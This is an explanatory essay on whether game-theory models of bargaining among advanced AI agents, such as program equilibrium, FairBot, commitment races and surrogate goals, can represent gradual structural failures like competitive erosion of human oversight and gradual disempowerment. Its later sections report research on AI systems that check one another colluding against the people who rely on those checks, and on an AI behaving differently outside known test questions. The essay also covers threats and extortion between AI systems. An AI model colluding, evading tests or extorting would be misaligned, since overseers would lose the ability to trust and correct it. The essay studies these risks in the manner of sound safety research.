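# Can models of bargaining between superintelligent agents capture gradual and structural AI failures?

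## The dispute and the concepts it uses

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, have used it to study how advanced AI systems might cooperate, threaten one another or strike bargains. Other researchers worry about harm that builds up over years, as companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do. People could end up with little say, even though nobody in particular took it from them. Researchers disagree about whether models of bargaining can describe such gradual harm.

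### Charge, defence and reply

The dispute starts from an argument that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot in our collective world-modeling* (2021). He argued that the communities most worried about AI catastrophe, by which he meant the effective altruism movement and the "rationalists" around the web forum LessWrong, had become biased towards ignoring "multi/multi" dynamics, meaning situations with several AI systems that serve several people or organisations. He attributes this partly to the fact that influential rationalists, and sometimes Critch himself, avoided the subject on purpose for a time because they feared that talk about whose values an AI would serve might set companies and states against each other. He also points to a 2015 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation,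 which began with one agent acting for one principal (the person whose wishes the agent is to carry out). Critch thinks that was a sensible place to begin, but he suspects that the institute's friends defended it for too long. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly reports that the vast majority of AI safety research so far has dealt with a single AI system, often with a single human.

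Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments under Critch's post. His impression was that fewer than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, dealt with several AI systems, compared with roughly 10 to 20% of the work in the communities Critch was criticising. He was counting work on game theory among AIs, protocols for reaching cooperative arrangements, possible solutions to bargaining problems, and AI designs that make bargaining less likely to break down. Critch accepted the comparison but said it missed his point, because he was measuring the community against the people who shift the balance of power in the world, and the average machine learning researcher is a low standard. Christiano granted that his colleagues think a good deal about how conflict hurts everybody and mostly avoid the question of who should gain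 or lose power.

A blunter defence is that the neglect is real but doesn't matter much. A commenter on the launch post of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, a team at Charles University in Prague, wrote that the boundary between AI developers and one AI is far more difficult and lethal than any other. On that view, the single system deserves most of the attention, and politics can be addressed later.

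The reply to Christiano's defence is that the research he lists was multi-agent but not structural. It dealt with a few highly rational agents and the failures that arose when they clashed. This reply is a composite, since no single author makes it in full. Critch comes nearest, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He published it in March 2021, before the exchange with Christiano, so the three steps are in logical rather than chronological order. There he asks where the technical safety work is on "agent-agnostic processes", his term for processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out the steps. He feared that there was almost no overlap between the people who think technically about AI catastrophe and those who think technically about such processes. Critch is interested in the older research himself, and his author page lists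 "open source game theory", the study of agents that can read one another's code. He also credits several earlier writers on races between AI companies and on structural risk, so he is not claiming that nobody had looked at these problems.

### The historical claim and the modelling claim

Two claims sit inside the reply, and they need different evidence.

The historical claim is that early cooperation and conflict research modelled only a few coherent, mutually transparent agents. Anyone can check this by reading the early texts. An agent is coherent if an observer can describe its choices as maximizing one stable utility function, a fixed numerical scoring of outcomes. "Transparent" here means source-code transparency, the assumption that each agent can read the other's program before acting. A program equilibrium, which depends on that assumption, is a pair of such programs where neither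 player gains by submitting a different one.

The modelling claim is that game theory cannot represent gradual and structural failures. The weak form covers only the early models, so later models that represent these failures would not refute it. The strong form covers every game model, including those not yet written, so one good counterexample would refute it. If the early researchers had better tools available but did not use them, the historical claim could be true and the strong modelling claim false.

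It is hard to find anyone who asserts the strong form outright. *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, suggests that game theory may suit interactions among a few agents with high stakes each time, and that complex systems theory may suit risks from a very large number of perhaps trivial interactions. The course also notes that modellers often assume the type of game, whether cooperative, competitive or mixed, stays the same throughout. Neither point proves that game theory cannot model gradual or structural failures. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group goes further, saying that almost all of game theory describes "horizontal" relations between agents at one level, such as two companies, and that there is no equally good mathematics for the "vertical" relation between a company and the employees who make it up. But Jan Kulveit,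 one of the group's two core members, wants to repeat game theory's success rather than discard the theory. In *Hierarchical Agency* he describes how scattered intuitions about war, gambling and board games became one formal theory, and hopes for a comparable breakthrough on agents composed of other agents.

### Games, equilibria and bargains

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how good each outcome is for each player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, though the players may all dislike the outcome.

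The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard illustration. In this version, two firms sell the same AI service, and each decides whether to keep the human reviewers who check its output or cut them to save money. The payoffs below are invented, and firm A's comes first in each cell.

| | Firm B keeps checks | Firm B cuts checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A cuts checks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

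If B keeps its checks, A gets 3 by keeping and 5 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 by cutting. A does better by cutting either way, and so does B, so both cut and get 1 each when they could have had 3. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the trap to two conditions. The first is dominance, which means that one strategy is best for a player whatever the others do. The second is Pareto-inefficiency, which means that some different outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. Together they guarantee a single equilibrium that is worse than an available alternative. Among identical actors, such an equilibrium exists only if both conditions hold.

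Researchers still use small tables like this to study AI risk. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, maps risks onto games in which two players each have two strategies. There are 144 such games, 12 of them symmetric, and the benchmark focuses on six familiar ones, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Games this small make it possible to examine every case, but their tables do not represent time. A table can show where the two firms end up without showing whether the reviewers disappear overnight or over ten years.

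A bargaining problem adds the possibility of a deal. It consists of the payoffs the parties could reach by agreement and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. The mathematician John Nash proposed as a solution the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Suppose two parties divide 100 units, value each unit equally, and get nothing if talks collapse. The product x(100 − x) is largest at x = 50, an even split. Now give the first party an outside option worth 40. The product becomes (x − 40)(100 − x), which peaks at x = 70. The first party would also get 70 if it had no outside option but could credibly threaten to inflict a loss of 40 on the other if talks fail. This helps explain why safety researchers took an interest in threats between AI systems. A threat can benefit the party making it without being carried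 out, but does great damage if it is carried out. By the same arithmetic, if one side's disagreement point gets a little worse every year, its share shrinks with each new deal, even though the rules of bargaining never change.

Evolutionary games do not assume that anyone reasons about strategy. A strategy is something that members of a population do, and strategies that earn more become more common, because firms that do badly close and newcomers copy those that do well. Suppose the firms from the table meet at random in a large market, and let p be the share that keep their checks. A firm that keeps its checks earns 3p on average, while one that cuts them earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Cutting therefore always earns p + 1 more. Under the usual "replicator" rule, which ties a strategy's growth to its payoff advantage, p falls at the rate p(1 − p)(1 + p). This rate is about 0.02 per unit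 of time when 99% of firms keep their checks, and 0.375, nearly twenty times as fast, when 50% do. As p falls, the average payoff drops from 3 towards 1. This can happen without any firm wanting or understanding it. Much of the strong modelling claim therefore depends on whether evolutionary games count as game theory, as they do in textbooks.

### What "structural" means

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the structural perspective to a policy debate that then divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically, most clearly with malice. Both labels direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, the faulty system or the guilty user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to also look further back, at how a technology shapes the incentives and surroundings in which people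 make decisions, and at how existing incentives shape the technology.

They distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have helped. Changing the malicious person would have helped in a case of misuse, as would a more careful engineer in an accident. From the structural perspective, in many situations the risk would be about the same whichever single agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off. Their historical example is the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, the railways helped to bring on the First World War even though the trains worked exactly as intended.

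The 2018 Uber crash shows how incentives can affect the safety of AI itself. A self-driving test car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

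*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that that crash can be both an accident and a structural failure. The post treats structure primarily as a perspective one can take on any risk, not as a separate category of risks. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, although one can ask how much structural causes matter for a given risk. The post does allow that some failures come from incentives alone. In some scenarios of slow AI takeover, competent people who mean no harm gradually hand over control because they cannot stay competitive otherwise.

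If structure is a perspective, no risk is non-structural by nature, and it is hard to call the early research "not structural" when bargaining models are about incentives and relations among actors. Later definitions make the phrase even harder to defend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, defines structural risks as harms from multi-agent dynamics that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. It adds that most harms from failing to align many AI systems with many people would be primarily structural. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses "multi-agent risks" for cascading failures and selection pressures as well as conflict and collusion. *Agentic Microphysics*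 (2026) likewise extends multi-agent risk to patterns across whole populations of agents.

Taken literally, then, the reply fails, but two points in it survive. The first concerns what happens if one actor behaves differently. When one AI system extorts another, changing only the system that makes the threat removes the harm. When a hundred firms are cutting their checks, one firm's restraint changes almost nothing and may put that firm out of business. By the standard of Shah and colleagues, a model of extortion is therefore a poor example of structural risk, and a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players is a good one. The second point is that a model can explain everything by incentives and still keep those incentives, the players and their options fixed throughout, whereas in the slow failures that worry people the options themselves change. It is therefore more exact to complain that the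 early models held the structure still than that they were not structural, and the texts can confirm or refute this complaint.

### Three slow dynamics

Gradual structural failure covers several mechanisms, and a model that fits one may not fit another.

In competitive erosion of oversight, each actor cuts human checks because rivals who cut them gain an advantage. For example, two takeaway restaurants might each pay someone to compare every bag with the order before it leaves. If one stops, it delivers five minutes sooner and wins customers, so the other soon stops too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the same among companies that use AI, where firms that maintain strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage against firms willing to hand over control.

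In a delegation cascade, each handover of work to AI makes the next one cheaper or harder to refuse, even without a rival. Similarly, a driver who always follows satellite navigation stops learning the streets, and after a few years can hardly get across town without it. The driver's knowledge of the town is a state variable, a quantity that carries the effect of past choices into later ones. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version called anticipatory disinvestment, which starts before the AI is ready. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers invest less in learning to do it, and the lack of skilled people then makes the takeover more likely.

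Institutional drift is the least noticeable of these mechanisms. An institution's rules stay the same, but their effects change because its surroundings do. For example, if a town never raises a parking fine, thirty years of inflation can turn a deterrent into a cheap parking fee. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states could similarly drift away from human interests, even if every AI system meets its specification.

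### Four tests for a model

The four tests below assess whether a model has captured a failure of this kind or only describes something that resembles it. The tests are this report's own and don't come from any of the authors cited.

The model must generate the change. A modeller who feeds in a falling curve for human oversight has assumed what the model should explain. The same requirement applies to verbal accounts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies what its subtitle calls a mechanism-based critique to two published scenarios of gradual disempowerment. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the table fails this requirement because nothing in it changes over time, but the evolutionary version meets it.

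The model must also work without a player who wants the end state. If it needs such a player, it describes a takeover, perhaps a slow one, and the older theory already covers takeovers. A player can still be to blame for an outcome it didn't want. In the discussion under Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" makes it sound as though no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The firms in the table know what they are cutting, and one may blame them for it, but each would rather be in the world where both had kept their checks, which is enough to meet this requirement.

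The model also has to explain why nobody reverses the change. A slow harm gives people time to notice it, and people do repeal laws and rehire staff. The table explains why neither firm goes back alone, but not why the two don't sign an agreement or why a regulator doesn't order the reviewers back. Kulveit and colleagues address this difficulty by arguing that pressure in one system spreads to the next, as when companies that profit from replacing people also gain the means to influence the state that might stop them. A model has to include something that prevents reversal, whether lobbying, lost skills or cost.

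Last, the model must make a prediction that could fail. A modeller who can choose the payoffs after the fact can produce an equilibrium to match nearly any history. The evolutionary game above is a little more testable, because it implies that careful firms disappear slowly at first and then fast, and a count of firms over time could contradict that. Such counts are scarce for AI. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, described the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised. With so few observed cases, a model that rules nothing out would be very hard to tell from a correct one.

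## What the early research on cooperation and conflict modelled

The idea of agents that read each other's code came from work on internet commerce, not from concern about superintelligence. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) was thinking especially of software that acts for its users, such as the simple agents that place bids on eBay. The paper starts from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that another program can read.

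### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other players' programs and then outputs a move. The game is played once. Suppose the two firms from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma use programs to decide whether to keep their human reviewers' checks. Each firm gets 3 if both keep their checks, 1 if both cut them, 5 for cutting alone and 0 for keeping alone. Both submit a program that keeps the checks if the two texts are identical and cuts them otherwise. The texts match, so both firms keep their checks and get 3. If one firm submitted anything else, the other's program would cut its checks, leaving the first firm with at most 1. Neither firm can gain by switching programs on its own, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

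Tennenholtz also proved a theorem for any number of players. Each player has a threat point, which is the payoff the others can hold that player down to if they all act against them. Every combination of strategies, including random ones, that gives all players at least their threat points is the outcome of some program equilibrium. In that equilibrium, all the players submit the same program, which lists the agreed moves and a punishment for each player. Each copy checks the text of the other programs. If one player has submitted a different program, the remaining copies make the moves that hold that player to their threat point.

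The theorem covers bad deals as well as good ones. In the firms' game, each threat point is 1. In one program equilibrium, B always keeps its checks while A tosses a coin, which gives A an average of 4 and B only 1.5. B accepts this because any other program would earn it at most 1. In another equilibrium, both firms cut their checks. So even if the firms can read each other's code, they still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

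Later authors call the program that cooperates only with exact copies CliqueBot. Its weakness is that it compares programs' text, when what matters is their behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that one irrelevant comment in the code is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. The same happens if one programmer works in C++ and the other in Python. In the version with many players, everyone else would punish a participant for a stray comment. A programmer could add a list of approved texts, but somebody has to decide in advance which programs belong on it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compared a population of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

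### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could determine whether it was safe to cooperate with an unfamiliar agent. The six authors included Christiano, who later defended this kind of research against Critch, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The 2014 paper uses proof rather than simulation to predict what an opponent will do, because two programs that each run the other to see what it does would never finish. Its central program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because every program can be encoded as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it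 has proved that the opponent will too.

The outcome is harder to predict when FairBot meets another FairBot, because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate and defects if it finds none. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection, in which neither finds a proof.

The logician Martin Löb settled the question with a theorem he published in 1955. It says that, for any statement P, arithmetic can prove the sentence "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because the sentence only says that a proof of P in arithmetic would be correct. The theorem also gives a way to prove P, since it is enough to prove that if P has a proof, then P is true.

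Take two FairBots, One and Two, possibly written by different programmers. Let A be the statement "One cooperates with Two" and B the statement "Two cooperates with One".

1. Two's code says that it cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A has a proof, B is true.
2. One's code says the same about B. So if B has a proof, A is true.
3. It follows that if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
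4. Anyone with a proof of the joint statement "A and B" can extract a proof of each half. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
5. Arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, because they follow from the two programs' code. Step 4 has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as P. Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot searches for a proof that the other cooperates, finds one, and cooperates.

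The argument depends only on what the programs do, not on how they are written. FairBot therefore avoids CliqueBot's weakness, since two FairBots still cooperate when they are written in different programming languages and, within limits, even when they reason from different axioms.

Barasz and colleagues saw it as a fault that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it would get a higher payoff by defecting. They therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a second proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. They also looked for a sense in which some program of this kind is the best possible, and ran into several obstacles.

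### Agents with limited computation

The agents of 2014 are logical formulas that can draw on proofs of any length, but a real computer has to stop searching at some point. Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave FairBot a limit of k characters per proof. With a very small k, FairBot finds no proof and defects. With an enormous k, two FairBots cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and all of them at first expected defection, because each program seems to be waiting for the other to move first until the search runs out.

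Critch showed that the two programs cooperate for large k by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Suppose one can prove in arithmetic that, for every k, a statement that depends on k is true if it has a sufficiently short proof. Then one can prove in arithmetic that the statement is true for all k above some threshold. The two programs don't need the same code or the same limit. They cooperate if both limits are large, each program's budget grows fast enough with the length of the opponent's code, and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its budget that the other cooperates.

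Critch presented his two-player, one-shot game as a starting point, not as a picture of the world. He proposed "beginning with the simplest cases we can currently state", and compared this to the way Thomas Schelling of the RAND Corporation began his study of nuclear deterrence with very simple games. It would be fairer to object that researchers stayed with such cases for too long than that the game leaves out most of society.

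*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) revived simulation with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates how the opponent acts against it and copies that action. The random element keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, because eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without simulating further. Simulation is also more practical than proof when the opponent is a large neural network, because proving anything about such a network's output may be impossible (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

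With three players the method breaks down. Each program has two opponents to simulate, so if the probability of stopping is ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below one half, this average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which sets how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game they play before they act. Their programs can then reach nearly every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem for any number of players. But the rounds exist only inside the programs' calculations, so they don't represent changes in the world over time, such as reviewers losing skills or firms closing.

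### Why rational agents fight

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI. Program equilibrium was one of many topics in the agenda, which concerns "cooperation failures" among actors with AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton thought such AI might change how well actors can make believable commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another's behaviour.

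The agenda borrows heavily from the study of war. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so it is puzzling that rational states ever fight. The political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations in 1995. The sides may be unable to commit to peace terms. Each may have private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

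Clifton sets the last of these aside with an argument from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.6, and a war costs each side 20. Fighting is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the stronger country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the weaker. If they instead hold a lottery with the same odds, they can expect 60 and 40. Both do better, although nobody has cut the territory in half. The lottery works only if they agree on the odds and the loser accepts the result, which leads back to private information and commitment. (Commitment is harder still when one side expects to grow stronger and so to have reason to reopen the deal.)

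Private information alone can cause a war even when a deal would suit everyone. Clifton cites a 2011 result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay about two sides who know what a war would cost but not how strong the other is. A peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough, because the settlement has to satisfy each side even if that side is as strong as it could possibly be. The historical claim is about mutually transparent agents, whereas here the agents' ignorance of each other's strength causes the conflict.

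### Commitment races

The success of a threat can depend on commitment. In a simple case, one party demands resources and threatens to do damage if the target refuses. After a refusal, carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off and could not undo the refusal. A rational target who expects the threatener to see this will refuse. The threat succeeds only if the threatener can show in advance that it can no longer back down. An AI system that can rewrite its own code and let others inspect it might be able to do that. The ability that lets two FairBots cooperate could therefore also make extortion work.

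Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described the resulting danger in 2019 as a commitment race. Clifton explains it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other does better to swerve and get −1 than to crash and get −10. Both drivers therefore have a reason to do this first, and if they do it at the same moment, they crash. Even if neither throws out the steering wheel, the game has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred.

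Transparency can prevent dangerous commitments or encourage them. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes it, but a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which a party promises to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. If both parties use the same method for choosing a fair split, both prefer this to the original game. Clifton says the idea is fragile because the parties may prefer different methods or estimate each other's payoffs slightly differently.

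A commitment race can end in disaster even if nobody wants it to, like the slow failures that worry Critch. But the damage in a commitment race comes from a few identifiable decisions, each of which one party could have chosen not to make. The harm also arrives all at once, when the parties carry out their threats.

### Surrogate goals

In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals, which might redirect threats towards something harmless if some threats will be carried out whatever anyone does. An AI system adopts an additional goal that it does not otherwise care about, and responds to threats against that goal just as it would to threats against its real ones. For example, a system might behave as if it badly wanted to prevent the destruction of some worthless object.

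Clifton works through a case in which the target acts through a representative that has adopted a surrogate goal. Each cell gives, in order, the target's real payoff, the payoff the representative acts on, and the threatener's payoff.

| | Threaten the real goal | Threaten the surrogate goal | Make no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | −5, −5, 5 | −5, −5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Refuse** | −10, −10, −2 | 0, −10, −1.9 | 0, 0, 0 |

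Without the middle column, this is an ordinary threat game with two equilibria. In one, the threatener threatens and the target gives in. In the other, the threatener makes no threat because the target would refuse. If the two parties fail to coordinate, the threatener may threaten and the target refuse, which costs the target 10. The middle column prevents this loss. Threatening the surrogate goal still earns the threatener 5 if the representative gives in, but costs the threatener 1.9 instead of 2 if the representative refuses. A rational threatener therefore never has a reason to threaten the real goal. If the representative refuses, the threatener destroys something worthless, so the target loses nothing.

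Extortion remains profitable under surrogate goals, since a target that gives in still loses 5. Surrogate goals also have to be believable, and the representative has to be about as likely to give in as the target would have been. A system might also adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third, and give up more resources in the process.

### What the models assume

The table compares the assumptions behind these works. Clifton's agenda has two rows because the assumptions in its sketch of AI systems that learn differ from those in its payoff tables about war, Chicken and threats.

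| Work | Players | Play | What they can see | Payoffs | Coherent agents? | State variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | Any number | One-shot | All source code | Fixed | The players are; their programs follow rules | None |
| Barasz and colleagues | Two | One-shot | All source code | Fixed | Not assumed; agents act on proofs | None |
| Critch | Two | One-shot | All source code | Fixed | Not assumed; agents act on short proofs | None |
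| Clifton, payoff tables | Two | One-shot | Varies | Fixed, though a target can adopt a surrogate goal | Mostly yes | None |
| Clifton, learning sketch | Two | Many steps | Varies | Fixed | Learners that pursue rewards | State of the training environment |

The entries on coherence only partly fit the historical claim. In Tennenholtz's game, each person who submits a program maximizes one stable utility function, but the program itself doesn't have to. FairBot, for example, follows a rule that gets it 3 against an unconditional cooperator when it could get 5 by defecting, so it doesn't maximize its payoff in the game.

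The learning sketch has the most in common with a slow failure. At each of many steps, two AI systems observe part of their surroundings, act and receive rewards. Before they start, they agree on a joint measure of welfare, which can take account of their disagreement points, and on the policies that maximize it. Each then watches for signs that the other has deviated and switches to a punishment policy if it finds them. Suitable test environments include games about scarce resources, where the remaining stock is a state variable because what the players take now can affect what is left later. But the sketch has two players with fixed reward functions, and its purpose is to keep a bargain in place. It does not model how the parties might gradually lose the ability to enforce one.

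Several passages in the agenda support the historical claim. Clifton writes that much of the discussion will concern "powerful agent-like systems", and that research on program games has mostly been limited to two players and a single round. The agenda formally defines social dilemmas, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but individual incentives can prevent it, only for two players. Clifton lists the restriction to two players as a limitation of current methods for getting learning systems to cooperate.

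Other passages count against it. Clifton says that catastrophic failures of cooperation may also occur among people who use narrow but powerful AI tools, and cites Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI will consist of many specialised services rather than one agent. Clifton's definition of cooperation failure includes social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods, and the agenda mentions pollution and the overuse of common resources. Clifton also warns that an AI system or its operators may run on "a complex network of decision-making heuristics" that no utility function captures well. A whole section covers humans in the loop. In experiments, people turn down unfair offers even when refusing costs them money, and Clifton asks whether AI systems that learn alongside others would pick up similar habits.

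These passages deserve some weight, but they are better evidence of what Clifton thought was important than of what anyone had modelled. The section on humans in the loop covers how people bargain with machines, whether they believe a machine's threats, and how to protect an overseer from extortion. It assumes that there is an overseer, whereas a model of competitive erosion would have to explain why the overseer remains in place over time.

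Clifton raises a few questions about slow change. One is how people's view of a machine's credibility might shift as they get used to dealing with machines. Another is whether AI systems that grow steadily harder for their overseers to understand would hurry to make commitments while others can still verify them. Clifton also suggests that early engineering choices may determine which peaceful bargaining methods remain available later. Familiarity, opacity and past engineering choices could each be a state variable in a model. The agenda leaves them as questions, which is reasonable for a list of future research, but this is weak evidence that the research had already covered them.

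### Bostrom on slow erosion

Early safety researchers had written about gradual loss, but mostly in another literature. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), published in the same year as Tennenholtz's paper, explored futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating "all forms of being that we care about". This loss requires no malicious actor. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy might be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits evolution rewards, in which case no single actor could reverse the loss.

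Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on "multipolar" scenarios, where no single agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, from an online reading group on the book, summarises the economic part. If machines can cheaply replace workers and governments regulate little, wages fall to roughly the price of the machine, which may be less than a person needs to live on. The owners of capital then receive all the income. If new minds can draw on a common pool of resources, the ones that copy themselves most dominate, and the population grows until resources run short. Bostrom thought parents could avoid this outcome by paying for their own offspring.

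*Superintelligence 18*, the next instalment, covers how such competition might change the minds themselves. Artificial minds could outsource more and more of their thinking and gradually stop being distinct individuals. They might also lose consciousness, if it doesn't help them earn a wage. Good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection under new conditions. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the book's image for an advanced economy with nobody in it to benefit, "A Disneyland with no children". The post explains that an agent that gives up earnings on principle has less to grow with than its rivals, and over time such agents die out. The careful firms in the evolutionary version of the Prisoner's Dilemma disappear for the same reason.

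Early safety writing did discuss gradual failure, though critics could fairly point out that it gave the subject little room. *Superintelligence 17* notes that the book gives little space to multipolar outcomes, and suggests that this probably doesn't reflect a wider consensus that a single dominant power is more likely or more important. Bostrom also reached his conclusions through economics and evolution, and none of them depends on two agents inspecting each other's code.

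### What the 2026 papers relax

Research on agents that read each other's code continues, usually under the name open-source game theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that each program sees all of the other's code. Each program instead receives a belief, meaning a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted. One program in the paper adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold. It lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, because a misleading belief can make it cooperate with a defector.

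The players are in Tennenholtz's game if the belief always identifies the right program, and in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma if it reveals nothing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information can also be useless. If both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, the equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. For example, a tester who only sees how an AI system behaves on known test questions cannot deter it from behaving differently elsewhere.

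Between the extremes, more transparency in the experiments increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged under the replicator rule. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a concern because they have in mind AI systems whose job is to check one another. "Cooperation" in the game therefore stands for collusion against the people who rely on the checks.

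They also settled an open question about a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length produces this program. By symmetry, the two must make opposite moves when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, while the more trusting program cooperates and is exploited.

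*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces proofs with learning. Each player is a set of adjustable numbers, like a neural network, and learns by small steps that raise its own payoff. In the simplest version, each player has one number, and its chance of cooperating depends on that number and, with a weight called γ, on the opponent's. When a player raises its number, it cooperates more, which lowers its payoff, but the opponent also cooperates more, which raises it. With the firms' payoffs and an even starting point, the loss and the gain are in the ratio 1.5 to 3.5γ. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation when γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43, and towards defection when it is below. When the players also had to learn the weight, starting from zero, they did not reliably reach cooperation.

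Both papers let something change over time, either the mix of programs in a population or the numbers inside each player. This improves on the older work, in which players simply arrive at an equilibrium, but the game itself never changes. Duclaux and colleagues use only the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. *Parametric Open Source Games* defines games for any number of players, but acknowledges that its examples are one-shot games between two symmetric players with full access to each other's parameters. It suggests larger populations and environments that unfold over time as future work.

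### Verdict on the historical claim

The word "only" makes the historical claim false. Tennenholtz's general theorem allows any number of players. Clifton's models of war depend on what the parties cannot observe about each other. Clifton also expected that a utility function would describe some actors badly, and FairBot does not maximize a payoff. Outside these works, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled a race in which several AI teams skimp on safety.

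A weaker version of this claim is mostly right. The detailed examples usually have two players who act once, and the research on program games does assume that players can read each other's code. Clifton, who had good reason to know that research well, described it similarly. This also limits Christiano's defence. He was right that his colleagues worked on games, bargaining and cooperation among AI systems far more than the average machine learning researcher did, but that work mostly concerned how a few parties could avoid conflict.

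The more precise criticism, that the early models held the structure fixed, fits these texts better than the claim about the number and kind of agents. In every formal model here, the players, the rules of the game and the real stakes stay the same. Only Clifton's learning sketch lets past choices change the situation in which the players later act, and that change happens in a training environment. Bostrom described the slow erosion of what people value as early as 2004, but none of these works combined his subject with the mathematics of bargaining.

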